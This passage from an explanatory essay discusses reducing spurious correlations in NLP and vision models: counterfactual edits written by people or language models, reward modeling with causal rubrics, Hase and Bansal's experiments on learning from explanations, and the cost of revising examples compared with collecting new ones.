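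Language models can now do the work of the people who revised the film reviews. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) identifies the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label. A language model then makes small edits that change the label but keep the phrase, and several other language models check the results. This counteracts the link between these phrases and their labels, but other spurious features may remain or become stronger, as negation did in the human revisions.

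Model-written edits can change spurious features along with causal ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score the answers of other language models. A language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one quality that should affect the score, such as accuracy. The rewrite might also be longer, which would teach the reward model to give longer answers higher scores. The method therefore adds pairs of answers that differ only in irrelevant ways and labels them as ties.

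Examples generated for one model may also not help another, as *CoBA* (2025) reports for text generated to counter several biases at once. People can check generated images by hand. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a generator edits an image towards another class, and a person or automatic checker judges whether the causal feature changed. The person only has to answer yes or no. If the edit failed and changed only the grass behind a cow, the image goes back into the training set as a counterexample, labelled "cow".

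### Telling a model which features matter

An explanation would be more efficient than a large set of revisions if a model could apply it to many examples. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) tested this with an artificial task. Each example is a list of 20 integers, and the label depends on which of two integers appears more often. A code at the start of the list determines which two to compare. The explanation gives the code's meaning as two pairs of integers, one that matters and one distractor, and a second code shows which pair to use.

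With 5,000 training examples and 500 different codes, RoBERTa's accuracy was below 65 per cent without explanations. When the system could look up explanations from training examples with the same code, accuracy exceeded 98 per cent. With ten times as many examples but no explanations, accuracy was only 87.1 per cent.

Hase and Bansal then tested whether explanations could steer RoBERTa away from a spurious feature. In one version of the training data, the distractor pair always pointed to the same label as the causal pair. Accuracy on test data without this correlation was only about 75 per cent, even though RoBERTa received the right explanation every time. RoBERTa had to learn what the explanations meant from the training examples, and none of those examples showed which of the two pairs to use.

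Giving RoBERTa only the two causal integers also failed, with accuracy again around 75 per cent. This happened even when the distractor pair was uncorrelated with the label in training, although the full explanation gave more than 99 per cent in that case. Hase and Bansal suggest that the two integers looked like part of the list, and that adding one of each didn't change which was more common. But this is also true of the four integers in the full explanation, so it doesn't account for the difference.

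Explanations written by people brought no significant improvement on three real datasets. With 5,000 examples from SNLI, accuracy was 84.8 per cent without explanations and 85.0 with them. On TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, explanations added 0.3 points with 5,000 examples, while doubling the number of examples added 1.3 points. But TACRED had only 169 explanations, so it was a weak test.

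Hase and Bansal conclude that an explanation has to apply to other examples, be in a form the model can interpret, and contain information the model can't easily infer from the input. The system must also be able to find the right explanation for a new example. Current language models interpret written instructions much better than RoBERTa did, so the second condition is now easier to meet. The method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* depends on this ability, because a language model has to turn the name of a causal quality into pairs of answers. The reward model then learns from these pairs as ordinary examples, so it doesn't have to interpret an explanation.

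Chang and colleagues also found that examples worked better than explanations. Marking the object in a photograph explains which pixels matter. They used these marks to penalise a network for being sensitive to the other pixels, which raised accuracy on mismatched backgrounds only from 47.5 to 48.5 per cent. Using the marks to create new pictures instead gave 54.2 per cent. A stronger penalty made the network focus on the object about as much as shuffled backgrounds did, but accuracy fell to 45.9 per cent.

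### The cost of a useful example

In pilot studies by Kaushik and colleagues, workers took about five minutes to revise a film review and four minutes to revise an SNLI sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid workers $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check of an SNLI revision. The project cost $10,778 in total and produced 11,504 usable revisions, or about $0.94 each. Huang and colleagues cite a project in which researchers wrote the edits themselves, usually in one to three minutes each. At that rate, 1,000 examples would take 17 to 50 hours.

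Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much an ordinary example costs. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new sentence pair takes about as long as editing an old one. If so, their results give no reason to pay for revisions as general training data. Joshi and He cite a similar finding that, for yes-or-no questions about a text, revisions helped only if they were much cheaper than new questions.

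The comparison is more favourable if the aim is to obtain counterexamples to a strong spurious correlation. If a feature matches the label in a share λ of ordinary examples, a revision that leaves the feature alone is a counterexample with probability λ, while a new ordinary example is one with probability 1 − λ. One revision therefore supplies as many counterexamples, on average, as

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

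ordinary examples. This is 19 when the feature matches 95 per cent of the time, but only 2.3 when it matches 70 per cent of the time. At 94 cents per revision, revising is the cheaper way to get counterexamples if an ordinary example costs more than about 5 cents in the first case or 40 cents in the second.
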